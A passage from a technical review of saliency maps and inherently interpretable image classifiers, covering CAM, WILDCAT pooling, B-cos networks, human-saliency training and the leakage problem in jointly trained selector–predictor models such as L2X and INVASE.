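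The experiment did not include random regions. The closest substitute is a comparison between the two ways of marking objects in the repaired inputs, where VisFIS reached 66.4% with the looser marks and 68.8% with the precise ones. Only the marks differed, not the network or the inputs, so this 2.4-point difference is good evidence that correct marks matter. The advantage of HINT and SCR remained small even under these favourable conditions. The argument about faulty data is therefore a better defence of VisFIS than of the methods that Shrestha and colleagues criticized.

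The benefit also doesn't carry over well to other settings. With LXMERT, a larger transformer network, VisFIS gained 2.8 points on the fully recognized questions, but HINT lost 2.2. On VQA-HAT, where people asked free-form questions and marked regions by unblurring parts of a photograph, the repairs brought no consistent benefit. Reich and Schultz attribute this partly to sparse annotations, which cover only 80 kinds of object, and partly to questions that need common sense as well as the right object.

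### Tests that a network can pass without looking

If a network can answer a test question correctly without using the relevant object, learning to use the object won't raise its score on that question. Measuring how often this happens requires a definition of good grounding. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) defines an answer as well grounded if it stays the same when the network receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones.

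Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, applied this measure to UpDn on VQA-CPv2. Counting any accepted answer as correct, the network answered 50% of the questions correctly, 14% with good grounding and 36% with poor grounding. Results on three other shifted tests were similar. A loss that merely reduces reliance on answer frequencies can therefore raise scores on the standard shifted tests, while one that improves grounding raises them little.

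The same researchers built a test in which the picture matters more. They kept each question but changed the relevant object in the network's input, for instance from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changed too. UpDn scored 16.3% on these altered questions, and fewer than 4% of all its answers were correct but poorly grounded. After training on repaired inputs, it scored 64.4%. None of these networks trained with a saliency loss, so the improvement came from the data alone. This test would be a good one for repeating the comparison of human and random regions.

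### Coarse regions outside question answering

Ordinary image classifiers allow a related comparison between precise and coarse marks. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, trained networks to recognize computer-generated faces, fake irises presented to a scanner, and abnormal chest X-rays. Their loss, CYBORG, weighs classification against the difference $\mathcal{L}_s$ between a human map and the network's class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM:

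$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_s(\text{human map}, \text{network's map}).$$

The control replaced the human maps with automatic outlines of the whole face, iris or lungs. The outlines exclude the surroundings but don't show which part of a face reveals that it is fake. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ and the form of $\mathcal{L}_s$ equally thoroughly for both kinds of map and trained each network ten times.

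With DenseNet, a standard network, the AUC for fake faces was 0.528 with ordinary training, 0.615 with the coarse outlines and 0.714 with human maps. For irises, the AUCs were 0.881, 0.900 and 0.929, and for X-rays they were 0.734, 0.739 and 0.762. Across three kinds of network and all three tasks, the coarse outlines gave 17% to 47% of the gain from human maps. The human maps also beat the outlines in all nine cases when Boyd and colleagues used a single setting for every task and network, so extra tuning doesn't explain the difference.

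These training sets were small (about 800 to 2,000 images), and many of the fake faces in the test came from generators the network had not seen. Extra guidance is more useful under both conditions. Ordinary training needed 2.4 times as many iris images and 6.1 times as many X-rays to match CYBORG. *Divisive Decisions*, which covers the same three tasks, found less consistent benefits. Training the correct class's map to match human marks, and the other class's map to match the inverted marks, raised the AUC for fake faces from 0.602 to 0.651. It didn't improve detection of fake irises or performance on test data similar to the training data.

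A whole-face outline is still partly right, so the part of the gain it preserves could come from regularization or from ignoring the background. Randomly placed regions would help separate these explanations, but they can overlap the spurious cue or the object by chance. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) avoids this by using images of digits with a decoy square in the corner, and arbitrary masks that cover neither the square nor the digit. Any gain with such a mask would have to come from something other than the mask's location.

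## Classifiers that produce a saliency map as part of the prediction

A classifier can also compute a saliency map as a step in its prediction. If the class score is the sum of the map's values, each value is that cell's exact contribution to the score, and training needs no region annotations or extra loss term. But the architecture must compute the score this way, and this restriction can change accuracy even when training uses only class labels.

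### Adding up a map to get the class score

Networks such as VGG-16 end in dense layers, where every value in the last feature maps feeds every unit, so it is hard to trace a score back to a location. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed these layers. They used global average pooling instead, which reduces each feature map to one number, and a single linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. Let $A^k$ be feature map $k$, as in the Grad-CAM formula, and $w_k^c$ its weight for class $c$. Pooling and weighting are both sums, so their order doesn't matter, and the class score is also the sum of the cells in a single weighted map. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average,

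$$M_c = \sum_k w_k^c A^k, \qquad S_c = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} M_c(i,j).$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. For example, on a grid of four cells, a "fur" feature map might have the values 3, 1, 0, 0 and a "wheel" feature map 0, 0, 2, 0. If the weights for "dog" are 2 and −1, the map is 6, 2, −2, 0, and the score is 6. The map is exact, but only for the last layer. Each cell depends on a large part of the photograph, so a high value in one cell doesn't mean the evidence was in the pixels directly beneath it.

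Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the changed networks on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. Both kinds of error rose:

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, with pooling | Change in top-1 error | Change in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | +3.1 | +1.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | +8.5 | +6.8 |
| AlexNet, two convolutional layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% | +2.3 | +1.4 |

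Zhou and colleagues describe the usual drop in classification accuracy as 1–2%, which fits the top-5 errors better than the top-1 errors. Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling and its loss must have another cause. The researchers had also removed some of GoogLeNet's later convolutional layers to get a finer map, with 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. That made the network less accurate at classification but improved the boxes it drew around objects, reducing top-1 localization error from 60.09% to 56.40%.

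Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Grad-CAM to avoid this drawback. On a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradients are the weights $w_k^c$, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from scale and the negative cells that Grad-CAM discards. On other networks, the cells of a Grad-CAM map generally don't add up to the class score.

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, extend the older idea by also removing the linear layer. Each class has a fixed group of $R$ feature maps, and its score is their average over all locations. The derivative of the score is then the same constant for every cell in the group and zero elsewhere, so averaging the group's maps gives the Grad-CAM map. Their network also limits how much each layer can change the features, so the maps of earlier layers turn gradually into the final one. They report good accuracy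 compared with ResNets on CIFAR and a subset of ImageNet. However, the maps share any weaknesses of Grad-CAM, and in a removal test they did worse than slower post-hoc methods that hide parts of the image thousands of times.

### Pooling only the strongest and weakest evidence

Average pooling rewards a network for finding every part of an object, because each low value reduces the average, whereas maximum pooling needs only one high value. In Zhou and colleagues' GoogLeNet, the two methods gave similar classification errors (35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for maximum pooling), and average pooling localized objects slightly better. The best choice may be different for a disease that occupies a small part of a scan.

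Aggarwal, Arun and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Trainable Saliency Maps in Medical Imaging*, used an existing design called WILDCAT, which lies between the two. It replaces the classifier's final layers with two pooling steps. The network first produces $m$ maps for every class and pools them into one class map $M_c$. It then takes the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values in that map and combines them:

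$$S_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{highest } k} M_c + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{\text{lowest } k} M_c.$$

Including the lowest values lets evidence against a class affect the score, and $\alpha$ sets how much. Suppose a map has 196 cells, with four over a patch of pneumonia at a value of 10 and the rest at 0. The average is about 0.2, and with $k=4$ the WILDCAT score is 10. If something unrelated to the disease raised all the other cells by 0.2, the average would roughly double, but the WILDCAT score would increase by only $0.2\alpha$. This kind of pooling could therefore make a classifier more accurate on small findings even if nobody looks at the map.

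Aggarwal and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, training each of eight standard networks both in its usual form and with the new pooling. The table gives classification AUC and, for the maps, the average area under a precision–recall curve that compares each pixel's saliency with the annotated region. Both measures run from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect.

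| Network | AUC, ordinary | AUC, WILDCAT pooling | Change | Map score, WILDCAT | Map score, best of seven post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.39 | 98.77 | +0.38 | 48.04 | 44.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 98.17 | 98.94 | +0.77 | 46.18 | 45.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.32 | 98.92 | +0.60 | 48.16 | 48.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 98.45 | 98.80 | +0.35 | 48.43 | 45.71 |
| ResNet-152 | 97.14 | 98.97 | +1.83 | 50.27 | 34.16 |
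| DenseNet-121 | 96.65 | 97.90 | +1.25 | 42.87 | 34.66 |
| DenseNet-169 | 97.39 | 98.10 | +0.71 | 45.56 | 37.27 |
| VGG-19 | 98.72 | 98.90 | +0.18 | 54.84 | 32.80 |

AUC rose for all eight networks, by 0.76 points on average. Aggarwal and colleagues report a gain of 0.5–1%, but only three of the eight networks fall in that range. The trained maps matched the annotated regions better than every post-hoc map except on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM was half a point ahead. The paper may have tested only six distinct post-hoc methods instead of seven, because the plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation have identical scores on seven of the eight networks. That looks like a mistake in the code or the table, though it wouldn't change the ranking unless the correct scores were much higher.

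### Why the AUC rose on the X-rays

Accuracy improved in all eight cases, which is unlikely to be luck alone. It is less clear that the gains have anything to do with interpretability, since the loss was ordinary cross-entropy on class labels and did not reward a well-placed map. The architecture produces a map, but it also changes how the classifier combines evidence from different locations, and that change would be enough to affect accuracy.

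The new design also had more settings to tune. Aggarwal and colleagues picked the best result over several learning rates for the ordinary networks, and over learning rates, $k$, $\alpha$ and $m$ for the modified ones. They trained more than 1,200 networks in all. They don't state which images they used to pick the best results. If they used the test images, the larger search gave the modified networks an automatic advantage. For example, if the AUC varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 50 runs would beat the best of 5 by about 0.3 points on average, even if all 55 networks had the same design. That is nearly as much as the gain on ResNet-18 or ResNet-101.

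The two largest gains may also have arisen partly because the ordinary versions of those networks had trained badly. The ordinary ResNet-152 scored 1.3 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-101, although it is a deeper version of the same network, and the ordinary DenseNet-121 had the lowest AUC of all. With the new pooling, the five ResNets were within 0.2 points of each other.

The task was also unusually easy because the researchers left out every image labeled "No Lung Opacity/Not Normal", so the networks only had to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs. AUCs were above 98, which left little room for any method to show a large benefit. The results also don't show how the networks would perform on abnormal scans without pneumonia, which hospitals also see.

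The best evidence against a link between map quality and accuracy comes from networks trained on the human boxes. For the five ResNets, Aggarwal and colleagues also trained RetinaNet, an object detector that learns to draw boxes around the disease. Its maps matched the annotated regions best, with scores of 53 to 58. Its average classification AUC was 98.04, practically the same as the ordinary networks' 98.09 and lower than the 98.88 with WILDCAT pooling. VGG-19 is also evidence against a link, because it had the largest advantage in map score and the smallest gain in AUC. But ResNet-152 improved a great deal on both measures, which is evidence for one. Settling the question would require giving ordinary pooling as many tuning runs as WILDCAT and including the excluded images.

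A radiology resident used the maps to examine the network's mistakes and found that it often misclassified normal dense structures, such as the root of the lung or the collarbone, as pneumonia.

### Attention maps that feed back into the classifier

In the designs so far, the map comes at the very end. An Attention Branch Network computes it halfway and uses it to change the features that the rest of the network receives. One branch classifies the image with a head similar to CAM and produces an attention map $M$ with values between 0 and 1. A second branch classifies again from the reweighted features

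$$g'(x) = \big(1 + M(x)\big)\, g(x),$$

and training minimizes the sum of the two classification losses. A cell with $M = 1$ passes on its features at double strength. A cell with $M = 0$ still passes them on unchanged, which keeps a bad map from destroying information. It also means that the classifier may rely on places the map leaves dark.

Farvardin and Chapman note that attention modules of this general type can suppress irrelevant features and improve a network's performance. But an Attention Branch Network adds layers and a second classification loss as well as a map. To tell which of these caused a higher accuracy, someone would have to train the same two branches without multiplying the features by the map.

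### Copying the decisions of an ordinary classifier

A network whose score is the sum of a map may be harder to train, even if it is able to represent an accurate classifier. Sengupta and Anastasio (2023), in *A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers*, separated these two problems. For a linear classifier, the score is the sum of the weighted pixels, and one can display the weighted pixels as an image. They wanted the same form for a nonlinear one:

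$$t = \sum_i T_i(f),$$

where $f$ is the image, $t$ is the score that decides between the two classes, and $T(f)$ is an image of the same size, which they call an equivalency map. They start from a finished black-box classifier and freeze the layers that extract its features. A decoder, a network that expands those features back into a full-size image, then learns to produce a map whose sum matches the black box's score. The labels play no part in this second stage.

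The copies were almost exactly as accurate as the originals. In detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, a four-layer black box was 83.33% accurate and its copy 83.0%, and on simulated mammograms and retinal scans the figures were identical. When the researchers instead trained the whole self-interpretable network on the X-ray labels from random weights, accuracy was only 73.2%. They compare this with 83.33%, which they attribute to VGG16, but that is the four-layer network's result and VGG16 scored 81.2%. The loss is about 8 points if the baseline was VGG16 and 10 if it was the four-layer network, or roughly 16 to 20 of the 200 test images.

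So the architecture can perform as well as the black box, but it didn't when trained directly on 2,000 images. The directly trained version had neither the trained feature layers nor the black box's scores to imitate, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Sengupta and Anastasio suggest that the trained layers gave a better starting point. The decoder also has to be large enough. The copy reached only 61% with no additional convolutional layers in each decoder block, compared with 79.3% with three and 83.0% with five.

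This training removes a loss of accuracy but is unlikely to improve it further, because its target is the existing classifier's score, including any mistakes. Training also constrains only the map's sum, so a decoder could put the whole score into one corner pixel and still achieve a perfect loss. CAM shares this weakness only in part. Here, though, an average of 89% of the most salient 1% of pixels lay in the radiologists' boxes, compared with 84% for integrated gradients and 12% for Grad-CAM. Sengupta and Anastasio acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that the map will always show where the evidence is.

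### B-cos networks

B-cos networks build the sum into every layer, so the map goes all the way down to the pixels. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds up the results, which equals $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length one, written $\hat{w}$, and raise the cosine to a power $B$:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\,|\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B}\,\text{sgn}\big(\cos(x,\hat{w})\big) = |\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}\,\hat{w}^{T}x.$$

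Let $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let $B = 2$. Weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$ point in the same direction as the input, so the output is 5, the maximum. Weights of $(1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so the output is $5 \times 0.36 = 1.8$, whereas an ordinary unit would give 3. A unit can therefore produce a large output only if its weights resemble the input. Training raises the score of the correct class, and because every unit has this limit, it can do so only by aligning the weights with patterns typical of the class.

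For any one image, the cosines are just numbers, so each layer acts as a matrix. Multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix for the whole network:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x, \qquad s_c(x) = W_c(x) \odot x.$$

$W_c(x)$ is the row for class $c$, and $s_c$ is the contribution map. The map's values sum exactly to the class score, provided the network has no bias terms (constants that each unit adds regardless of the input). In the example with weights $(1, 0)$, the contributions are 1.8 and 0.

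As with integrated gradients, though, an exact sum doesn't determine the effect of each feature. Setting the second feature to 0 leaves $x = (3, 0)$, which points in the same direction as the weights, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second feature had a contribution of 0 but still lowered the output, because $W(x)$ depends on the input.

Böhle and colleagues evaluated the maps with the grid pointing game. They put nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and computed how much of the positive saliency for each class fell on the photograph of that class. A uniform map would score 11%. This test needs no human-drawn boxes, and it is harder to score well on by highlighting the centre of the picture. On CIFAR-10, a higher $B$ improved localization. Accuracy was 93.5% at $B=1$, 93.8% at 1.25, 93.2% at 2 and 92.4% at 2.5, so mild pressure to align did not lower accuracy, while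 stronger pressure lowered it by up to about one percentage point.

On ImageNet, three of the first four B-cos networks were 1.1 to 1.9 points less accurate than the ordinary versions, and one was 0.6 points more accurate. A larger set of results followed in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). All eleven convolutional networks with the standard 90 epochs of training lost accuracy, by 0.2 to 2.0 points and by 1.1 on average. Their contribution maps scored 86 to 93% on the grid test, more than 60 points higher than integrated gradients on the ordinary networks. Other architectures varied more:

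| Architecture | Difference from the ordinary network (points of top-1 accuracy) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 600 epochs | −1.4 and −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny and base, 600 epochs | −5.0 and −4.4 |
| Vision transformer: tiny, small, base, large | −10.3, −5.2, −0.9, −0.7 |
| Vision transformer with four convolutional layers in front: tiny, small, base, large | −5.3, −1.2, +0.3, −0.1 |

Larger transformers lost much less accuracy, perhaps because they have spare capacity. ConvNeXt may have lost accuracy partly because other researchers had tuned its training recipe for the ordinary version.

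The study also compares the eleven convolutional B-cos networks with ordinary networks trained without bias terms, and the B-cos networks are 1.6 points more accurate on average. This comparison fairly isolates the effect of the cosine, but not the full effect of interpretability on accuracy, because the map also requires removing the biases. Some of the comparison networks also seem to have trained poorly. Without biases, the ordinary ResNet-101 reached about 70%, less than the much smaller ResNet-34.

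### Converting a trained network

If much of the accuracy loss comes from difficult training, starting from a network that already works should help, as it did for Sengupta and Anastasio. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) observed that an ordinary network is almost a B-cos network with $B=1$ and biases. They set $B$ to 2, deleted the biases and trained for another 90 epochs. Because a converted network has had more training than the original, they also trained ordinary networks for the same 90 extra epochs. The last column below gives the proper comparison for accuracy.

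| Network (top-1 accuracy on ImageNet) | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos | Ordinary, equal extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
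| Transformer, small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Transformer, base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Transformer, large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| With convolutional layers, tiny | 72.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| With convolutional layers, small | 75.7% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| With convolutional layers, base | 76.8% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| With convolutional layers, large | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

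Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the originals, which Arya and colleagues present as evidence that conversion can improve accuracy. But when the ordinary networks were given the same extra training, they were more accurate than the converted ones in ten of the twelve cases, and by about three quarters of a percentage point on average over all twelve. The extra training also explains most of the largest drop in accuracy, which was in the newer ResNet-50. It fell from 80.9% to 77.3% on conversion, but the ordinary version fell to 77.7% under the same training, evidently because the new training recipe was worse than the original one.

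One variation, which kept the weights at length one as in the original B-cos design, did better. The researchers tried it on six of the transformers. Three reached 76.9%, 78.0% and 78.3%, each 1.1 points above its ordinary counterpart with equal extra training. The other three stayed below theirs. The ordinary networks didn't have normalized weights, so the gains may come from the normalization and not from the pressure to align.

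The ResNet-18 experiments show that map quality can improve greatly with almost no change in accuracy. As $B$ increased from 1.25 to 2, the grid score rose from 68.1% to 87.4%, while accuracy on matched data stayed between 71.5% and 71.6%.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions and can classify photographs into classes it was never explicitly trained on. After training on ImageNet images, the converted version scored 59% on ImageNet, compared with 60% for the original. Accuracy fell more on other tests, from 41% to 33% on ObjectNet, from 61% to 52% on ImageNet-R and from 54% to 37% on identifying car models. A likely reason is that the conversion used far less data than the original training.

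*FaCT* (2025) extends the design by combining B-cos layers with a component that breaks the network's features into concepts, so each concept has an exact contribution to the output and a location in the image. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies the design to graphs, where the inputs are nodes and the links between them.

### Pneumonia X-rays again, with B-cos

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pneumonia images as Aggarwal and colleagues, but apparently without excluding the ambiguous ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an AUC of about 83, compared with 98 in the earlier study, which gives an idea of how much easier the exclusion had made the task. The researchers trained each network 15 times and varied both augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and oversampling (showing the rarer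 class more often).

| Training recipe | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | AUC, ordinary | AUC, B-cos | Recall, ordinary | Recall, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.4% | 83.0% | 83.7 | 83.5 | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| Heavy augmentation | 83.4% | 84.1% | 83.5 | 87.7 | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| Heavy augmentation and oversampling | 83.5% | 80.5% | 83.3 | 86.7 | 50.6% | 74.8% |

The researchers chose the last row for their main results, where the B-cos network detects many more cases of pneumonia but is 3 points less accurate overall. The difference in recall disappears without oversampling, so it comes from predicting pneumonia more often, not from recognizing it better. The higher AUC is more interesting because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for predicting pneumonia. The gain of 4.2 points is several times the standard deviation across runs, which was 1.0 or less.

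However, that gain appears only with augmentation, which had little effect on the ordinary network. All the figures come from the last epoch, so the ordinary network may have overfitted by then, and stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap. The B-cos architecture may also make better use of varied images. Both explanations concern how the networks learn from limited data, and neither requires the B-cos map to be good.

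The maps on these X-rays were poor at first. They had a grid pattern, which the researchers traced to layers that shrink the feature maps by keeping only every second value. Filtering out fine detail before shrinking removed the pattern. With heavy augmentation and oversampling, the overlap with the annotated regions rose from 4.7% to about 10%, while AUC hardly changed and accuracy fell by about another point. On a second set of X-rays with 14 kinds of finding, the same fix raised the overlap from 2.3% to more than 5% but lowered AUC from 91.9 to between 87 and 88.

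## Training one network to select features and another to predict

A B-cos classifier receives the whole image, so even a pixel with a contribution of zero can affect its prediction. Hiding the unimportant pixels seems stricter, because the classifier can then use only the remaining pixels. A second network can learn which pixels to keep. If the classifier is already trained and fixed, this second network only produces post-hoc maps. Training the two networks together creates a new classifier, whose accuracy can be far higher than the content of the selected pixels justifies.

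### A masking network for a finished classifier

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to produce masks for image classifiers with fixed weights. The network takes an image $X$ and a class $c$ and outputs a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. The mask should keep a small region that is enough for the classifier to recognize the class, and the classifier should not be able to recognize the class from the rest of the image. These aims can conflict. In a photograph of seals, part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, but a mask had to hide a much larger region before the classifier stopped recognizing seals.

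The masking network learns by minimizing

$$L(M) = \lambda_1 TV(M) + \lambda_2 AV(M) - \log p_c\big(\Phi(X, M)\big) + \lambda_3\, p_c\big(\Phi(X, 1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}.$$

$TV$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth masks, and $AV$ is the average mask value, which favours small ones. The logarithm rewards masks that preserve the class, and the last term penalizes any evidence for the class outside the mask. The settings for ImageNet were $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$. The small exponent $\lambda_4$ strengthens the penalty when little evidence remains outside the mask. Lowering the probability there from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the loss by about 0.78, compared with only 0.2 if the exponent were 1.

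The function $\Phi$ fills the hidden parts from another image $A$:

$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M).$$

The content that fills a masked region can itself affect the prediction. A green patch, for example, may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". A mask can also change the prediction through patterns too faint for people to notice. Dabkowski and Gal therefore drew a new filling $A$ each time, so that the masking network couldn't rely on any one filling. In half the cases $A$ was a heavily blurred copy of the image, and in the other half it was a random colour with added noise.

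For GoogLeNet, boxes drawn from these masks had a localization error of 36.9% on ImageNet, compared with 41.7% for input gradients and 46.3% for a box placed in the middle of every image. The classifier's accuracy does not change because its weights are fixed.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared a fixed classifier with one that kept training on masked images. They stored 30 versions of the changing classifier and trained the masking network against samples from this pool. With their best pair of objectives, using the pool instead of the fixed classifier reduced localization error on held-out images from 35.7% to 33.4%. One reason may be that it is harder to produce masks that exploit the quirks of many classifiers than those of one.

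However, Phang and colleagues warn that a mask trained against a fixed classifier describes that classifier, while a mask trained against the pool highlights whatever any classifier might use. The better localization is therefore not evidence of a more faithful map. They score the maps but don't report whether the continued training made the classifier more accurate.

### Training the selector and predictor together

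L2X ("learning to explain") and INVASE go further and train a selector and a predictor from the start. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write their common objective as

$$\max_{\beta,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_\beta(s \mid x)}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(y \mid m(x,s)\big) - \lambda R(s)\Big].$$

The selector $q_\beta$ takes the whole input $x$ and samples a list $s$ with a 0 or 1 for each feature. The function $m$ keeps the features marked 1 and overwrites the others. The predictor $p_\theta$ then computes the probability of the correct class $y$ from the masked input. The logarithm of this probability is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss, and $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept. Together the two terms reward accurate prediction from few features.

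Keeping or dropping a feature is an all-or-nothing choice, so backpropagation can't pass a derivative through it. *Learning to Explain* (L2X; Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. L2X adds random noise to the selector's scores and applies a softmax that puts nearly all the weight on one feature. It repeats the draw $k$ times and takes the largest weight each feature received, so at most about $k$ features are selected. L2X thus uses a hard limit on the number of features, the same for every input, instead of a penalty.

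*INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. The selector gives each feature a probability of being kept, then decides on each one independently. Training raises the probability of selections that led to good predictions. A third network, the baseline, classifies from all the features, and the selector's reward depends on how well the predictor does relative to the baseline. This comparison makes the training signal less noisy without changing which selections are best.

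Chen and colleagues designed L2X to explain an existing model, so its training labels came from that model's output. The predictor is then a surrogate that learns to imitate the model, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this use from training on the real labels, where the selector and predictor together are the classifier. Selection can affect classification accuracy only in the second case.

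Chen and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with 99.7% accuracy, and had L2X choose 4 of the 49 patches in each image. When they gave the original network only those patches, its predictions matched those it had made from the full images 95.8% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the network's own predictions, not accuracy. The network had never trained with the selector, which is an important safeguard.

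### A digit signalled by one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on the real labels of all ten MNIST digits and let it select only one pixel per image. It was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels. If each pixel were either black or white, a classifier that saw the same pixel in every image could give at most two different answers and would be right for about 20% of the images at best, so the pixel's value can't explain the 96% accuracy.

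The explanation is leakage through the mask. The masked input contains the values of the kept features, but it also reveals which features the selector kept. Since the selector looks at the whole image, it can classify the digit and pass on the answer through its choice. A simple code for ten classes would work as follows:

1. Number the pixels from 0 to 783, and reserve pixels 0 to 9 for the ten digits.
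2. The selector looks at an image and classifies it as, say, a 7.
3. It keeps pixel 7 and masks the other 783.
4. The predictor has learned that an image with only pixel 7 visible is a 7.

Pixel 7 is in the top row, where nearly every image is black, so its brightness does not help the predictor. Together, the two networks are as accurate as the selector is on whole images. A saliency map made from the selection would show one black pixel in the margin next to a correct prediction.

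(This version needs a special value for masked pixels. If masking sets pixels to zero and black is also zero, a kept black pixel looks the same as a masked one. The selector then has to use bright pixels, for instance one on the stroke of each digit, in a position that stands for that digit.)

The objective favours such a code. If the penalty counts features, it is $50\lambda$ for a selection of 50 pixels that really identifies the digit and $\lambda$ for the code. If both predict equally well, the code scores better by $49\lambda$. Strengthening the penalty increases this advantage, although one might expect it to give a simpler explanation.

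Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that

- the input determines the class exactly, with no noise;
- there are no more classes than features, $K \le D$;
- the selector keeps or masks each feature independently, and masked features receive a value that never occurs naturally;
- the penalty $R$ increases with the number of features kept.

When the number of features $D$ is at least the number of classes $K$, the selector and predictor that maximize the joint objective keep at most one feature for any input. The proof uses the fact that keeping exactly one feature gives $D$ different masks, enough to assign one to each class. The selector can therefore transmit the class perfectly through its choice of a single feature, and any solution that keeps more features incurs a larger penalty without predicting better.

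The problem remains when labels are noisy, because a mask can stand for a list of class probabilities instead of a single class. On MNIST, there are 307,721 ways to keep two pixels or fewer, so the choice of pixels can signal many degrees of uncertainty, such as "70% a 4 and 30% a 9", without using the pixels' values.

The result describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. INVASE performed well on MNIST too, with 93.1% accuracy, but its selections looked much the same for every digit. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimization with so many features. They also built a jointly trained control, BASE-X, which signalled some 1s and 7s by keeping few or no pixels.

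### Features that only decide which others matter

Leakage can also make an explanation incomplete even when the features it shows are correct. Some features matter mainly because they determine which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can keep only the heart scan for patients with abnormal troponin and only the X-ray for the rest, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The explanation then omits troponin, although it matters for every patient.

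The researchers prove that leaving out such switch features improves the joint objective when each branch uses a different set of other features. Dropping the switch lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ per input without making predictions worse. L2X has no such penalty, but the same thing happens if someone sets $k$ to the smallest number of features that predicts well.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the branches needn't use different features; the class only has to depend on which side of a threshold a feature falls. Suppose a café's ice cream sales depend only on whether the temperature is above 25 °C. The selector can mask the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a masked temperature means a warm day. The predictions stay perfect, but on those days the explanation omits the only relevant feature. If a feature is equally likely to fall on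 either side of the threshold, a selector can omit it for at least half of the inputs without reducing accuracy.

Both groups measured this with artificial data containing eleven random features. The sign of $x_{11}$ decides which of two formulas generates the class, so a correct map always includes $x_{11}$. In one version, the class depends on $x_1x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative and on the squares of $x_3$ to $x_6$ otherwise. Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE included $x_{11}$ for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. When they added $x_{11}$ to INVASE's selections wherever it was missing, the share of relevant features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%, so nearly all the relevant features INVASE had missed were $x_{11}$.

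### Training the predictor on random masks

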